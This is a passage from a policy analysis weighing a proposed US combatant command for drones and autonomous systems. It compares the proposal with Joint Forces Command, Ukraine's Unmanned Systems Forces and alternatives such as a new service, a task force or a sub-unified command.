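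Carr draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the pace of change. He thinks this technology "does not lend itself to a unified command with centralized control", and wants the services to push it down to their lowest levels. His argument is good for cheap scouting drones, which a squad can try, break and replace, but weaker for shared software, because a squad can't fix a fault in the program that keeps a thousand aircraft from colliding.

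The last argument for a command is its standing. Its commander would have the same rank as the service chiefs, a component in each service and direct access to Hegseth. A chief who wanted to spend drone money on tanks would find that commander harder to ignore than a purchasing office.

However, an officer doesn't need a combatant command to have four stars. Two four-star generals run offices broadly similar to the drone manager's. General Michael Guetlein runs the Golden Dome missile defense program, and General Dale White oversees a group of major Air Force programs that includes the B-21 bomber. Air Force officials credit White's arrangement with helping to steady the troubled Sentinel missile program, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Hegseth could have put a four-star officer in charge of drones in June and seen whether that was enough.

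A combatant commander would still have more authority than Guetlein and White do, notably over assigned forces. But if Autowarcom mainly buys and supports drones for others, it will rarely use that extra authority.

Cancian of CSIS expects a long process for all of Hegseth's initiatives. Delay matters more here than in most reorganizations because speed is the main reason for having the command. If it takes three years to become useful, the drone manager will already have done most of the urgent work.

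### What a command might make worse

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, fears that a separate command would separate drones from the officers who have to win the battle. He is dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, part of the Air & Space Forces Association, whose *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) quotes him at length. He thinks the military should organize around objectives and campaigns, because drones and AI "do not constitute an independent theory of victory". He expects a separate chain of command to complicate targeting, communications and supply, leaving gaps that an enemy would exploit.

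Suppose Central Command wants to attack an air defense site with 200 drones and eight crewed fighters. The drones have to arrive first and draw the enemy's missiles, then clear the area within minutes so that the fighters can come in. A commander who controls both the drones and the fighters can change the plan with a single order. If the drone crews answered to another four-star officer in the United States, two headquarters would have to agree on the timing, the frequencies and what to do if half the drones failed.

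The Senate provision largely answers this objection, because it would normally leave regional commanders in control of the fighting. But Hegseth hasn't adopted that limit, and it may not last if he does. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, told Responsible Statecraft that the command would face the same incentives as other commands to expand its mission. A commander who has trained the military's best drone unit may well argue that only his staff can use it properly.

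The association's other main objection is to giving a combatant command a purchasing job. It accepts that such a command can sometimes buy highly specialized equipment. But it wants the people who develop crewed aircraft to develop unmanned ones too, and the same for submarines and armored vehicles. A drone that escorts a fighter has to match the fighter's range and speed and share its data link. If the two have different buyers, a late change to the fighter can leave the military with an expensive drone that can't keep up.

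This problem is serious for a few large systems but barely affects most of what the drone manager buys. Nobody has to design a $20,000 attack drone around a particular tank. Hegseth let the Air Force keep its fighter escorts in June, so he seems to accept the association's point where it is strongest. A command based on the Senate's broader definition of unmanned systems would need a similar agreement on which systems stay with the services.

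The association also has interests to protect. In the same letter, it thanked the committee for requiring the Air Force to keep at least 1,800 fighters and for authorizing multiyear purchases of the F-35. Responsible Statecraft notes that weapons contractors help fund the Mitchell Institute. Wicker has interests too. He used much of his column on the command to praise Mississippi's drone industry, and mentioned that Saronic, which makes the boat used in the Hormuz rescue, is expanding there.

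Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts the command would become "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, another think tank, worries that troops will forget how to fight without robots and be helpless when an enemy disrupts the robots. A commander whose budget depends on drones has little reason to raise that worry. But the services already lobby for fighters, ships and tanks, and an advocate for cheap drones might offset that lobbying a little. Logan's objection is more convincing if the same commander also judges whether the drones work.

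If Autowarcom directed drone strikes, its commander would also have urgent decisions to make every day, and would usually have to put off procurement work such as battery contracts. Space lost attention to more urgent work in the same way under Strategic Command before 2019. The creation of Space Command is therefore a fairly good argument for keeping Autowarcom out of operations if Hegseth wants it to be good at procurement.

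### Joint Forces Command, closed in 2011

The US military used to have a four-star command, Joint Forces Command, whose main job was to prepare forces and change how they fought. The command, based in Norfolk, Virginia, took that name in 1999. It trained units from different services together, developed joint doctrine, and recommended which units in the United States should go to other commanders.

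It even had a limited form of the authority to buy equipment that Hegseth wants, under the 2003 law on joint experiments. GAO found in 2007 that the command had used this authority to get some equipment to troops faster than usual. But the law provided no money, and the command struggled to pay for its projects and then for their upkeep. Autowarcom could easily have the same trouble if Congress gives it authority without a budget.

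In 2002 the command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million and showed what can go wrong when a headquarters tests its own ideas. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the enemy and sank 16 American ships in the simulation with a surprise missile barrage and small, cheap boats. The organizers refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do. He gave up his role and complained that they had scripted the outcome. The organizers had a fair reason to continue, since they had thousands of troops in the field and other things to test. But they were also testing concepts their own command had developed, and Van Riper had just defeated a force using those concepts.

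In August 2010 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, recommended closing Joint Forces Command, which had about 2,800 military and civilian positions and some 3,000 contractors. Gates considered joint training and doctrine valuable, but did not think they needed a four-star combatant command. He also thought it added an unnecessary step to sending forces abroad, and that the services had by then largely accepted working together. Virginia's politicians fought hard to keep the command, but it closed a year later.

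Grazier told Responsible Statecraft that entrenched interests would make a robotics command hard to close. Gates closed Joint Forces Command, a large command, in a year, so it is possible, at least for a determined secretary looking for savings. Sampson expects the functions and people of a closed headquarters to move elsewhere. That fits the case better, because the Pentagon kept roughly half of Joint Forces Command, mostly under the Joint Staff.

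Joint Forces Command is an imperfect comparison because it mostly produced training and doctrine, whose value to the military was hard to measure. Autowarcom would deliver machines, so a regional commander could tell within weeks whether they had arrived and worked. It could also have far more money. But the committee hopes its command will eventually hand drone training back to the services. If it does, a future secretary could reasonably ask Gates's question about whatever remains.

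### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

Committee staff said in June that Ukraine's example had influenced them. In February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, which began work that summer as a separate branch of the military. They have their own commander and fighting units, some of which fly attack drones at the front while others strike refineries and bases deep inside Russia. Russia set up a similar force in 2025.

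Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader who built one of Ukraine's best-known drone units, has led the force since June 2025. He has said that it makes up about 2 percent of the military and accounts for around a third of the targets the military hits. Even if his count is generous, this is a remarkable result. But the force took in several of the country's best drone units, including Brovdi's own, and they were already very effective when they joined, so the figure doesn't measure how much they gained from a common headquarters.

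Drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month, of around 400 types. Most of the growth in drone use did not depend on the new force. Ordinary Ukrainian brigades have their own drone units, and many had them before 2024. Delta, the software that connects the drones, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. The volunteers added functions as troops asked for them. The online store where units choose their drones is also separate from the force.

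Ukraine has a specialist drone force and drones in nearly every brigade. This should calm some of the critics' fears, because creating the specialist force did not take drones away from the infantry. But Ukraine's experience also weakens the case for Autowarcom. Hegseth wants one organization to handle both buying and fighting, while Ukraine has done well with much of its buying kept outside the drone force.

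Ukraine's circumstances differ greatly from those of the United States. Ukraine is fighting one war on its own territory, where an engineer can drive to the front, while an American engineer may be 7,000 miles from the crew whose drone has failed. Ukraine also uses many people for each drone strike. Bondar and Mande count three to six for a typical strike by a single small drone, including the pilot, an engineer and someone watching for jamming. Ukraine drafts soldiers, so it can find these people more easily than the US Army, which would have to take them from other units.

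Senators cited the Ukrainian force as a reason to create Autowarcom, but the two differ most in the type of organization. The Ukrainian force recruits its own people and sends its own units into battle. Autowarcom, as its mission stands, would be a headquarters that leaves most recruiting to the services and most fighting to the regional commands.

### The alternatives

Creating a new American military service would be closest to what Ukraine did. The service would have its own recruits, budget and promotions, so it could fix the shortage of trained crews directly. The Senate committee considered this before settling on a command, after a debate that one official described to Air & Space Forces Magazine as "very long, very spirited and very useful". The committee was probably right to reject the idea. Congress could build the Space Force largely by renaming Air Force Space Command, because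 most of the military's satellite operators already worked there. Drone pilots, by contrast, are spread across infantry companies, ships and air bases, and moving them into a new service would leave those units without pilots.

The most ambitious alternative comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has also started a drone company. *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (Waterman, 2025) describes SCSP's plan for a Digital Command that would take over Cyber Command's work and add electronic warfare and information operations. A new Digital Warfare Corps, in effect a small military service, would staff it. Ylber Bajraktari, an SCSP vice president, compared the command and the corps to Space Command and the Space Force, but admitted that "the analogy is imperfect".

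SCSP treats sensors, AI and autonomy as parts of one system, in which sensors supply data, AI helps commanders decide how to respond, and autonomous weapons act on the decision. This grouping makes sense for a drone company whose radios the enemy has jammed, because specialists in jamming would work in the same headquarters as the people responsible for the data that drones depend on. SCSP's proposed Digital Command would replace an existing command, so the number of combatant commands would stay at eleven.

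But SCSP also wants a third organization, a Joint Warfighting and Innovation Command that would develop concepts and pay for new technology. This would be close to a revival of Joint Forces Command with more money. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* argued that the existing commands are designed for problems confined to one region or domain, while the most serious threats cross those boundaries. A war with China would cross them, but that doesn't mean the Pentagon should reorganize cyber operations, electronic warfare and innovation all at once. Congress would have to approve at least the new service, and Cyber Command would have to keep defending military networks during the reorganization.

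A task force is much easier to set up than a combatant command. Task Force 59 and the counter-drone task force both started without a new law or a new four-star post, and a defense secretary can close a task force when its work is done. But a task force usually borrows its people. A sailor who spends two years with unmanned boats may then return to a destroyer, and the Navy may never use that experience again. Task forces are good for experiments, but Autowarcom's supporters want a lasting organization.

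Bondar and Mande thought DAWG was the existing organization best suited to bring work on autonomy together. It is new and works across the services, so it has fewer old systems to protect. DAWG's director, Major General Steven M. Marks, told senators in March that the group was already using streamlined purchasing authorities to "prove out a new way of warfare" (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*).

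DAWG would have to take on a lot more to do Autowarcom's job. A transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) shows that the Pentagon had assigned the smallest drones to the Drone Dominance program and larger one-way attack drones to DAWG that spring. DAWG also has no authority over how the services train or promote drone crews. Hegseth could expand it within the drone manager's office at little cost, and Congress has already shown some willingness to fund it. A larger DAWG would probably improve purchasing, but the services would still be responsible for training and promoting the crews.

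The sub-unified command that Hegseth promised in April would go further. Under Special Operations Command, it could have resembled Joint Special Operations Command, the permanent headquarters there for the military's most sensitive raids. Inside Government Contracts considered Special Operations Command, which already has the staff and legal authority to buy equipment, the natural parent. A permanent command would also give companies reason to expect continued demand for drones and give drone specialists somewhere to build a career.

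The weakness of putting the new command under Special Operations Command would be the parent command's other work. Special Operations Command equips elite troops in fairly small numbers, while the Army may need hundreds of thousands of cheap drones for ordinary infantry. The head of Special Operations Command might come to treat those drones as a third priority, as General Hyten treated space. Shanahan made much the same argument against a subordinate Space Command in 2019, and it is the part of that precedent that most helps Hegseth's case.

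Still, Shanahan was asking for a full command to run satellites that troops depended on every day. Autowarcom has no such operations to protect from neglect, so a year or two under another commander would carry less risk. That period would let West and Strasiser test their buying methods with existing purchasing powers, and a president could make Autowarcom a full command later, as Trump did with Cyber Command. Hegseth has not explained publicly why he dropped the sub-unified command between April and September.
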